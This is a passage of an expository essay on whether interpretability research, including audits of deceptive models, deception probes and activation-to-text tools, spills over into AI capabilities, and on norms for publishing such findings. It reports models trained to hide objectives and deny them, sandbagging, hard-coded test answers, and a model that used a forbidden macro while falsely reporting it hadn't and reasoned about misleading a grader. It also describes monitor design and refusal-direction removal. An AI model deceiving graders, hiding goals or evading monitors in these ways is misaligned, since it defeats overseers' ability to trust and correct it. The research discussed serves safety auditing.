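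### Why general gains are rare

Editing a neural network is riskier than correcting a faulty line of code, because the network uses the same components for many purposes. A change that corrects one answer can spoil others, as with the neurons for Bible verses. Finding the responsible components also takes skilled work for each error. A developer who instead collects a few thousand similar failures and trains on them can fix the whole class, including cases nobody has examined, without knowing what the cases have in common.

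Registers avoided this problem, as did Shi's training loss, because each addressed a fault that affected many inputs in the same way. The vision models lacked a place to store information about the whole image, and fine-tuning consistently failed to change the layers that the second hop reads. More of the usual training examples would probably not have fixed either fault. Fixing faults like these is most likely to yield general gains, but a researcher who starts from a single wrong answer usually can't tell in advance whether such a fault caused it.

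## Detecting deception and auditing for hidden objectives

Auditing models for deception looks like the kind of interpretability research least likely to improve capabilities. People trace errors to their causes in the hope of building a better model, whereas an audit produces a finding about whether a model is concealing something, such as that it secretly favours one country or that a particular answer is probably a lie. That finding doesn't lower the model's loss or make it cheaper to run. It also usually applies to only one model, so it is of little use to people designing the next one.

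That reasoning applies to the audits' verdicts. But auditors also build and publish the tools they use to reach them, and tools that reveal what a model is concealing may also reveal other things about it.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and describes its training. The model first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training. Some preferences were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disliking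 advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

This model's underlying objective is to do whatever reward models score highly, even when those scores are mistaken. An auditor who asks it for an omelette recipe may notice chocolate among the ingredients, which is only one effect of that objective.

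*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams identified the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed.

It isn't clear how much interpretability contributed. In a later experiment, AI agents acting as auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one that wasn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way of searching the training data. When they let their own agents search only the pretraining data, the agents often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the documents almost immediately. A developer auditing its own model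 also has the training data, but if an objective arose by accident, the data would presumably not include documents describing it.

### Probes for lies

Deception probes check individual answers rather than looking for a standing objective, as auditing games do. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, following Zou and colleagues, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, including one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

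Depending on the test, the probe ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. One reason is the number of false alarms. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. A probe with a 95% detection rate would catch 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

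Such a probe is more useful as a first filter that takes little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system, in which activation probes are the bottom layer, "Layer 0". The layers above it are a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

Early probes also had trouble with kinds of deception that were missing from their training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) cite a study from the same year in which probes were ineffective on models with a hidden goal. The researchers behind *Telling FIBS* addressed this with much more data and larger probes. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, half of which contain a statement that the model believes to be false. Because it is hard to establish what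 a model believes, they mostly used cases where the conversation itself shows this. For example, a tool might report that a test failed, after which the assistant tells the user that it passed.

To check an agent, the researchers insert a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers and compare the probe's scores for the two, which cancels out anything in the context that raises both. On one set of simulated office and coding tasks, the best probe ranked steps in a forbidden side task above innocent steps 98.7% of the time. The strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions did so 97.7% of the time and cost orders of magnitude more to run.

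A second experiment matters more than the one-point lead because the lies in it could not be detected from the text alone. Two models denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other, and the researchers removed the reasoning so that the conversations looked alike. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, so the activations contained information about the goal that was missing from the text.

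These results come from artificial situations. The agents in the first experiment had instructions to pursue the side task, and researchers trained the hidden goals into the models in the second. A model that learns to deceive without anyone intending it might represent the deception differently. Also, only 5.5% of the training conversations include any reasoning.

### Auditing many models at once

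One auditing game isn't enough to tell which tools work best, and people can't play it again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to train the model to show each behaviour and two to train it not to admit it.

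The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. It investigated each model 16 times with each additional tool and made ten guesses per investigation. For several of the tools, the table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
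| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that do use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

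Some of these failures occurred because the agent didn't follow up on useful evidence. In a model that cheated by hard-coding the answers to tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering for honesty failed for a different reason. Steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't engage in, and the agent followed these false leads.

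In other cases the internal tools clearly helped. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. But with two of the prompting tools, it found the behaviour in 15.

### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, but auditors often don't know what to look for. *LatentQA* introduced a more flexible method, which trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. The training requires examples with known answers, and a leading question can cause the model to guess plausibly instead of using the activations.

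The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs neither questions nor labels for its main training. It uses two networks, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖².

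If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it and the error stays high. The team measured quality as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The networks first learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

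This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning rather than in a private code between the two networks. False details are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. The team therefore trusts broad themes more than details, and claims that recur at several tokens more than claims that appear once.

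Agents using the tool could discover the hidden objective of the model from the 2025 auditing game without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The autoencoder's training text also contained none of the invented documents, so it wasn't just searching them. However, the test covered only one model with one objective, and the result depended on choosing the right layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced mentions of reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't.

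### Audits of released models

Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, using a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this explanation. References to deception appeared only where the model misreported the tool's result, so the team concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

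In a more worrying case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros (short commands that stand for longer ones), but it used one and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The descriptions contained reasoning about how to mislead a grader, none of which appeared in the model's written output.

Auditors also need to know whether a model recognizes a test, because it might behave better when it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said that it suspected a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards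 or away from this awareness changed the counts in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the counts measure something real, but they can't be used to measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

Simpler methods can be enough. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes earlier work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a plain difference between activations worked and ambitious reverse engineering didn't help.

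None of this guarantees that a model is honest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. It bases this on several kinds of argument, including experience with earlier models and with deliberately flawed training, but acknowledges that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

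### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team turned increasingly to this kind of work. Lindsey describes a preference for research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that Claude models have taken harmful actions against real systems, and Anthropic has to explain what led to them.

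Translating a model's activations into text has proved easier than fully explaining its mechanisms, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. According to Lindsey, the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The team's new priorities also include basic research on how models generalize, partly to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. Anyone who could predict what a model will learn from a dataset could also use that knowledge to make the model more capable, so this research seems more likely than the monitors to improve capabilities.

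### Routes to a capability gain

The best evidence of spillover from auditing comes from the Opus 4.6 audit. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The activation-to-text tool showed that the model had, on very slight evidence, represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This led the team to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, which the team suspected were the cause. It then found such examples.

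A model that answers in the wrong language is a worse product, and finding the faulty data is the first step towards fixing it. The tool's builders meant it for general use, and it found this bug without modification. Auditing tools have therefore helped to diagnose a capability problem in a commercial model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how much the model improved once they knew the cause, though, and the gain may have been small. An engineer who thought of it could also have searched for training examples whose prompt and response were in different languages.

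Other auditing tools are just as general. *AuditBench* tested steering vectors and the logit lens, and the logit lens had already helped inspire methods that save computation by letting a model stop early. Auditing shouldn't get credit for those savings, since the logit lens came first, but they show that a tool's uses depend little on why researchers adopted it.

Detecting deliberate underperformance could improve capabilities more directly. If a developer discovers that a model can write better code than it does, they have a reason to train it until the ability appears. In a 2025 auditing game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models had been trained to underperform, and auditors who could only query the models couldn't reliably identify which ones. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance. But this was ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers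 had hidden the ability themselves. Interpretability could plausibly improve a model by revealing an ability that its developer didn't know about, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate that.

A lie detector would probably catch only some hallucinations. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood by what the model believes, so a true statement can count as a lie. Most hallucinations are presumably false statements that the model doesn't represent as false, so even a perfect lie detector would miss them. It would help only when a model has some internal sign that it is making things up, as Gemma evidently did in Goodfire's experiments with probes for false claims. Those probes reduced hallucinations, but they were trained on fact-checked claims, not examples of deception. Deception probes might conceivably do the same, but this hasn't been shown. The larger probes in *Telling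 FIBS*, which read many tokens and layers at once, might detect false claims better than simpler ones if trained on the right labels.

Goodfire's work also showed that a probe can serve as a training reward at a small fraction of the usual cost. A deception probe could be used the same way, for example to penalize a coding agent that claims to have fixed a bug it hasn't. That would make the agent more honest and probably more useful, since it could no longer earn a reward by pretending. But training against a detector can weaken it, so a developer who relies on a probe for monitoring has a strong reason not to use it as a reward. That reason is weaker for a company that wants better products and has other monitors.

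Cheap monitoring may also have a commercial effect. A company that pays a large model to check every step of an agent's work could lower the cost of running the agent by using probes for most of the checking. Hollinsworth and colleagues have measured good detection at a much lower cost, so this saving is achievable. It is limited to companies that would otherwise have paid for the monitoring, and a company that wouldn't have monitored its agents at all would gain only safety.

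### Low spillover and usefulness

Research can also have low spillover because it doesn't work. A steering method that makes an auditor worse at finding hidden behaviours won't help anyone build a stronger model, but that isn't a merit of the method. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that other methods handle badly. If they aren't, the scarcity of capability gains from auditing is weak evidence of what better tools would bring.

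The activation-to-text tool gives some reason for concern. It is among the most useful auditing tools so far, and its ability to suggest unexpected explanations helped agents find a hidden objective and also led Anthropic to the faulty training data. Further improvements will probably make it better at finding both.

Deception probes suggest that a method can get better at detecting deception without becoming more useful for improving capabilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues made their probes much better at catching lies by adding data and enlarging the probes. A developer who reads the results learns how to build a better lie detector, but doesn't learn of a new layer, a better learning rate or a more efficient way to generate text. A probe's score for one chosen property is less informative than a paragraph about whatever the model represents, so it is less useful both to an auditor with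 no hypothesis and to an engineer looking for bugs.

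## Does the target of a study predict its spillover?

Research on how transformers reuse earlier text helped change the transformer architecture, while research on catching lies has taught developers little about building stronger models. In 2023 a commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, argued that such differences arise because exploratory research on how transformers work in general contributes to capabilities, while research aimed at a model's values or another safety property mostly doesn't.

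The commenter compared two research programmes. Anthropic's circuits team wanted to understand transformers and their training as a whole, and every capabilities paper the commenter knew of that used interpretability relied on that team's work. A smaller group studied only values and produced activation addition, Turner and colleagues' steering method, the only new alignment technique the commenter could trace to interpretability.

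### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

- Findings about how networks work in general have many possible uses.
- Capability uses are easier to find than safety uses, and more people look for them.
- Findings about one safety property have few uses outside safety.
- Researchers can tell in advance which kind of finding a study will produce.

Interpretability research could have many possible uses in capabilities work but very few actual ones. Another participant in the H3 discussion argued that if mechanistic interpretability has done little for safety, people should be equally pessimistic about what it can do for capabilities. But capabilities researchers have used interpretability in some cases. Potts cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a method for tracing what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. He also credits close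 study of how transformers represent word positions with helping to make very long inputs possible. Shovelain and McKernon quote a report that two capabilities papers had cited the induction-head research as a core motivation, and that their authors had confirmed this.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, had earlier argued with Neel Nanda that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models. In March 2024, after reading the Mamba paper, Chan wrote that this argument seemed substantially weaker. He still gave interpretability little credit for Mamba, because researchers had long tested models on toy tasks and Mamba's designers didn't use Olsson's measure of induction.

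A goal may be easy because there are many ways to reach it, in which case one more way adds little. A participant in the H3 discussion made this point, and it weakens the premise about ease. Suppose developers already have fifty ways to make training slightly cheaper, while safety researchers have no reliable way to detect a hidden goal. One more method would hardly help the developers but could help the safety researchers a great deal. An extra method still has some value to developers because they can combine methods, as the Qwen team did with gates and short convolutions. But Gundlach and colleagues found that combined gains are often smaller than you would expect from the separate gains.

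When more people are looking for capability gains, somebody is more likely to exploit a published finding, but it is also more likely that somebody would soon have found the same improvement without it. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* imagines the whole field rushing to exploit interpretability after one impressive result, and warns that even this might produce less progress than people would have made anyway.

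Many safety findings have few other uses, but the methods behind them are more widely useful. For example, a direction that separates one model's honest answers from its dishonest ones is useful for little else, but the procedure for finding it works for almost any concept. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the Google DeepMind team, argues that interpretability contributes to safety mostly through its methods, because today's models are too different from future ones for most specific insights to be directly useful. If that is right, the methods are both the most valuable part of safety-targeted research and the part most likely to be used for other purposes.

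Some safety findings can also backfire without any change of method. The same team cites its discovery that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. Removing the direction defeats the model's safeguards, which helps people who want to misuse it but doesn't make it more capable in general. Another participant in the H3 discussion worried that studies of when models understand their own situation would help someone strengthen that ability. Chan replied that behavioural tests would probably give such a person the same information more easily.

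It is also unclear how much researchers can know about spillover in advance. A reader who responded to the DeepMind team argued that nobody can identify the uses of the most important breakthroughs beforehand, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have done so before inventing their theories. Evidence from other sciences partly supports this view. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) estimates that for every patent produced by small firms with US Department of Energy grants, other inventors produced three more because of spillovers, many of them in technologies substantially different from those the grants targeted. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that about 35% of US National Institutes of Health grants for disease-oriented research led to patents, compared with 30% of other grants. Knowing that a project had a practical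 target therefore helped only slightly in predicting whether anyone would find a commercial use for it.

However, patents are a loose analogy for improvements to AI models, and the 2023 argument requires only that safety-targeted work spill over less on average, not that anyone foresee particular inventions. The commenter thought researchers could choose projects whose uses, if any, would be for alignment, and could predict those uses in broad terms, which is much easier than the forecast Newton faced.

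### One tech tree

A more basic objection is that the two kinds of knowledge aren't distinct. In another 2023 discussion, about whether to publish interpretability research, one participant argued that it is "all one tech tree", meaning that the same discoveries lead to both safe AI and powerful AI. The same quantum mechanics underlies both reactors and bombs, and the same theory of neural networks will probably underlie both alignment and capability. Some insights might help one a little more than the other, but researchers might not learn which until years after publishing them.

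The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq made the most demanding version of this case, arguing that detecting deception reliably would take far deeper understanding than anyone had. His rough standard was that researchers should be able to write a language model by hand in C, without training it, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He thought anyone who understood models that well could probably also build much better ones, since developers had found current architectures largely by guesswork. On this view, a study that carries no risk of improving capabilities probably doesn't help alignment much either.

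Soares also judged the danger by how far an insight could advance capabilities rather than by its subject. Some companies now hope for a single body of knowledge that serves both safety and capabilities. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to see and control what models learn throughout training, and describes this as the start of a very deep technology tree.

The evidence so far doesn't show understanding and capabilities growing in proportion. Scaling laws brought large capability gains although nobody could explain why they held. Work on sparse models, which are trained from scratch to have simple circuits, shows the reverse. In December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team described his team's progress on these models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares their results with a well-known 2022 circuit that used over two dozen attention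 heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the approach can't itself scale to frontier models, so the team has gained a lot of understanding but no method for building stronger models.

Bushnaq could reply that neither example involves understanding as deep as he had in mind. That is true, so nobody can test his claim yet. A reader of Gao's post doubted that anyone ever will, because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could fully understand one. If so, safety researchers will have to make do with partial understanding, which can be lopsided.

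Supporters of ambitious research also argue that it may solve problems nobody knew to target. Gao compares it to switching from scattered print statements to a proper debugger and suddenly discovering several wrong assumptions at once. Nanda's experience at Google DeepMind partly supports this. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, while simple probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. This is a good reason to fund general research, but it doesn't refute the claim about spillover, because a tool that finds problems nobody was looking for will find capability problems too. Anthropic's activation-to-text tool did so when it helped explain why a model answered in the wrong language.

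### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by the question researchers started with and the strongest evidence of a capability gain.

| Target | No practical gain shown | Gain in an experiment | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mechanism | Grokking; the learning coefficient; the rhyming circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku; the hybrid of base and reasoning models | Retrieval heads; representation fine-tuning (ReFT) | Scaling laws; hyperparameter transfer; induction heads, through short convolutions |
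| Safety property | Deception probes; hidden-objective games; persona vectors; the activation-to-text tool | Steering for truthfulness; probes for settled answers | None |
| Performance | None | Outliers and 8-bit storage; repairs for two-hop questions; probes as rewards | Attention sinks; attention gates; limits on attention scores; register tokens; protection for rare reasoning words |

The hypothesis fits these cases fairly well. Three of the nine general-mechanism cases reached adoption, and none of the six safety cases did. But if the three adoptions were distributed at random among those fifteen cases, all three would be general-mechanism cases about 18% of the time. Hyperparameter transfer could also belong in the performance row, since Yang, Hu and colleagues wanted to tune large models with less compute. Moving it there raises that probability to 31%.

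The age of the findings could explain some of the difference. The three adopted general findings date from 2020 to 2022, and the short convolution took about three years to get from H3 to a released Qwen model. All six safety cases date from 2023 or later, so developers have had less time to use them.

These cases are also far from a random sample. People write about findings that prove useful, so the table omits hundreds of general studies that produced no improvement. The average study of attention heads may be no more likely to improve a model than the average study of deception.

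Adoption was most common in the performance row, as expected of research intended to improve models. Many of the researchers also worked at companies that could use their results in the next model. The team that found the scaling laws was likewise at such a company, and went on to lead the GPT-3 effort. Adoption may therefore depend as much on who does the research as on its target.

### Cases that don't fit

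Steering was the commenter's main example of targeted work, but it is an awkward case for the 2023 argument. Activation addition came out of research on values, but the paper presented it as a way to draw out more of a model's capabilities, and other researchers soon used the same arithmetic to change how models reason. According to another participant in the H3 discussion, Li's similar method for making models more truthful drew on earlier work on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from a board game. So a general finding led to a safety method, and people now use related techniques for many purposes.

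That generality has been useful for safety. The DeepMind team reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Steering is widely used but has mostly produced modest capability gains, so a method's popularity is a poor measure of its spillover.

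Research on grokking is an exception in the other direction, since it studied learning in general but has found little use. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who generally favoured the work, thought there was some chance that Nanda's explanation of grokking would help developers train models to generalize faster. Nanda said this was the kind of interpretability he worried about least, because it concerned toy models far from the frontier. He has been right so far, and he judged the risk by how far the finding was from real models rather than by how general the question was.

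The 2023 commenter also expected that solving superposition would do more for capabilities than for alignment. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to solve this, and no developer has documented a better architecture that came from them. But the DeepMind team reports that the autoencoders still leave out a significant part of what the activations contain, so the forecast remains untested.

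Attention sinks are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Engineers studied them to make models cheaper to run, and other researchers later studied the massive activations behind them mainly to understand how models work. Both groups examined closely related parts of the same mechanism, and either could have found that attention heads need somewhere to put spare attention. Developers could have used the finding whichever group published it.

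### Other predictors

If the content of a finding matters more than the question that led to it, three features of the finding might predict spillover better than the target does:

- **It concerns a quantity tied to training loss.** Developers already measure loss in every run, and a lower loss usually helps with many tasks at once.
- **It suggests a cheap edit,** such as a new setting or a few lines of code.
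- **Small models give a reliable test of the edit,** so developers can find out whether it works before risking a large run.

No published study has tested these predictors. They are inferred from a few selected cases, and the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Finding | Tied to training loss | Cheap edit | Reliable small test | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
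| Hyperparameter transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ReFT | Only in fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grokking | Only on toy tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Steering for truthfulness | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Rhyming circuit | No | No | – | No |
| Deception probes | No | No | – | No |

Grokking and induction heads were both general questions, so the target can't separate them, but the predictors can. The predictors also suggest why the target seems to work. Loss measures how well a model predicts all kinds of text, so research on learning in general is more likely than research on honesty to concern loss. The target would then be a rough proxy for the features that matter.

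The predictors match the cases in this table partly because they were drawn from them, and they do worse on cases outside it. Register tokens reached released vision models, although tests on the smaller DINOv2 models would have missed the fault they repaired. Findings about inference can save a lot of money without changing the training loss, so a fuller version of the first predictor would include running costs. ReFT had most of the right features, but developers already had LoRA, which suggests that a finding also needs to do something existing methods don't.

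If a change is easy to make and quick to test, developers or an automated search may find it without interpretability research, as Google's Primer search found the short convolution. These features may therefore be better at predicting which findings developers will use than how much sooner those findings lead to an improvement.

New cases could settle which account is better. Under either account, developers should adopt something like Lindqvist and Orvieto's recall training if it keeps working in larger models, because it has all three features and recall is a general mechanism. Its adoption therefore wouldn't separate the two accounts. A better test would be a study that traced flattery to one training setting and found that changing the setting also lowered the loss. If the 2023 argument is right, such a study should have little spillover because its target is a safety property, but if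 the three features determine spillover, developers should adopt the change quickly. A complete circuit map of one small model would test the reverse case, since its target is general but it wouldn't give developers anything obvious to change.

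## Choosing and publishing projects with low spillover

Researchers have to choose projects before anyone knows which features of a study best predict its spillover. Much of the advice on how to choose dates from 2023, soon after H3 appeared. In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Lawrence Chan recalled that people on Twitter were worried about H3 because it was a capabilities advance that came from interpretability. Their concern prompted Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to discuss whether researchers should publish such findings. They wrote up their conclusions in April 2023 and consulted several colleagues, whose opinions differed widely.

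### Publishing some findings more widely than others

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that whether to publish a finding depends on how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended showing findings with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organizations first, and publishing those with low capability potential widely.

Researchers can choose how widely to share their work. A private document reaches a handful of colleagues, and a post on an alignment forum reaches more people, many of whom care about safety. A preprint or conference paper reaches a much larger audience, most of whom are more interested in improving AI systems than in safety. Hobbhahn and Chan argued that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, so researchers can often get that benefit without publishing as widely as possible. But they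 don't fully control how far their work spreads. Neel Nanda's explanation of grokking circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

Hobbhahn and Chan also ranked kinds of work by risk. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can lead to major changes in architecture or training. They thought detection methods such as probes carried less risk, and that papers that merely document another circuit carried very little. This ranking has held up fairly well. Induction heads influenced later architectures, while no circuit found in a large production model is known to have done so. But probes have proved more versatile than the ranking suggests, since researchers have also used them as training rewards and to end a model's reasoning early.

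They advised caution by default, because nobody can take back a finding once it is online. They also expected a small number of publications to have most of the impact, so a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one is safe. For example, if one finding in 50 would do serious harm, a researcher who published five at random would have about a 90% chance of doing no serious harm. But the largest safety benefits are probably just as concentrated, so a cautious researcher might hold back one of the most beneficial findings.

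The rule is hard to apply because effects are hard to foresee. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that researchers who are unsure ask someone more senior, but senior people disagreed even about work that was already public. One participant in the discussion admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful, while another thought it could be hugely beneficial by drawing many researchers into the field. A private opinion about an unpublished result can't be very reliable if experts can't agree about a famous one after it is published.

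### Sharing within a committed group

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares wanted researchers to stop sharing their work publicly once it could significantly advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He supported a network across organizations whose members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that secrecy hampers research and would make it harder to grow the field, which he thought was important.

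No such network existed in 2023. Lucius Bushnaq proposed building one before anybody needed it, with vetting and confidentiality agreements, or at least promises of secrecy. He feared that setting it up later would take time when time was most scarce. Another participant suggested keeping findings within a single research group, but had no good solution for independent researchers, who don't belong to one.

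A more basic difficulty with secrecy is that many interpretability researchers work for AI developers. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind kept a finding internal, competitors and academics would not see it, but the colleagues who train the next model still might. That could even give the company an advantage. A secrecy rule would have to apply inside companies too, and a company has little reason to keep a useful finding from its own engineers.

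Secrecy also slows research. A reader of Soares's post argued that people underestimate how much, because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. In this reader's view, interpretability research also produces tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. If each change makes a tool 10% better, five changes improve it by a factor of 1.6 and twenty by a factor of 6.7, so a closed group with few contributors would soon fall behind. The reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models easily.

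This is a good argument for publishing software and methods, but it is weaker for a simple idea such as giving each token access to its neighbour. An architecture designer can use that idea after reading one paragraph, and thousands of users wouldn't improve it much. The field would lose least by keeping insights like this secret, but secrecy might also achieve little, because simple insights are often the easiest for others to find, as when Google's Primer search found the short convolution.

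### Choosing different research

Stephen Casper, a colleague whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought it may often be better not to start work that is too risky to publish. Even unpublished work can leak or inspire imitators. He added that people who do risky work should have no financial stake in its results. He also noted that many methods for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse, and thought publishing these methods might be especially important.

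Nanda also considered the choice of research more important than secrecy. He suggested that researchers ask, before publishing, whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought more indirect effects were too hard to trace, and that trying would paralyse people. He cared more about the field's culture, and said he would be sad if pushing hard to make models better became its high-status work.

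Nanda's question would probably rule out a paper whose only result was a faster training recipe. But it would allow the study of induction heads, which greatly increased understanding, even though Nanda named induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concerned him. He may have intended this, since he thought that understanding superposition, for example, was well worth some advance in capabilities. His question is therefore better at identifying research with little safety value than research with high spillover.

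Another proposal from 2023 was to ask whether a project gives people more control over a model or only a clearer view of it, and to treat projects that give only a clearer view as more dangerous. By this test, a deception probe is riskier than a steering method. If anything, the cases suggest the opposite, since researchers quickly reused steering to improve reasoning.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure safety and general capabilities side by side, an approach that relies less on foresight. Researchers can then look for methods that improve safety but leave capabilities almost unchanged. Such methods exist for anomaly detection, the task of flagging unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without changing accuracy much.

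The same approach can narrow a project. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Raising accuracy advances capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They also reject the argument that safety researchers must first build more capable models to study them, because the rest of the field will build those models anyway.

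New researchers probably don't need these rules. Hobbhahn, Chan and Nanda all thought that newcomers worry too much, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a capabilities advance. That seems right, given how few findings by experienced teams have been used in a released model. One contributor favoured publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research, because they thought the AI safety community had much bigger problems.

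### The case for seeking capability gains

Potts gave nearly the opposite advice in a document written for a 2025 meeting organized by Goodfire and Anthropic. He advised the field to achieve more concrete improvements in models and to "diversify away from AI safety". He wanted researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, which is close to the definition of high spillover.

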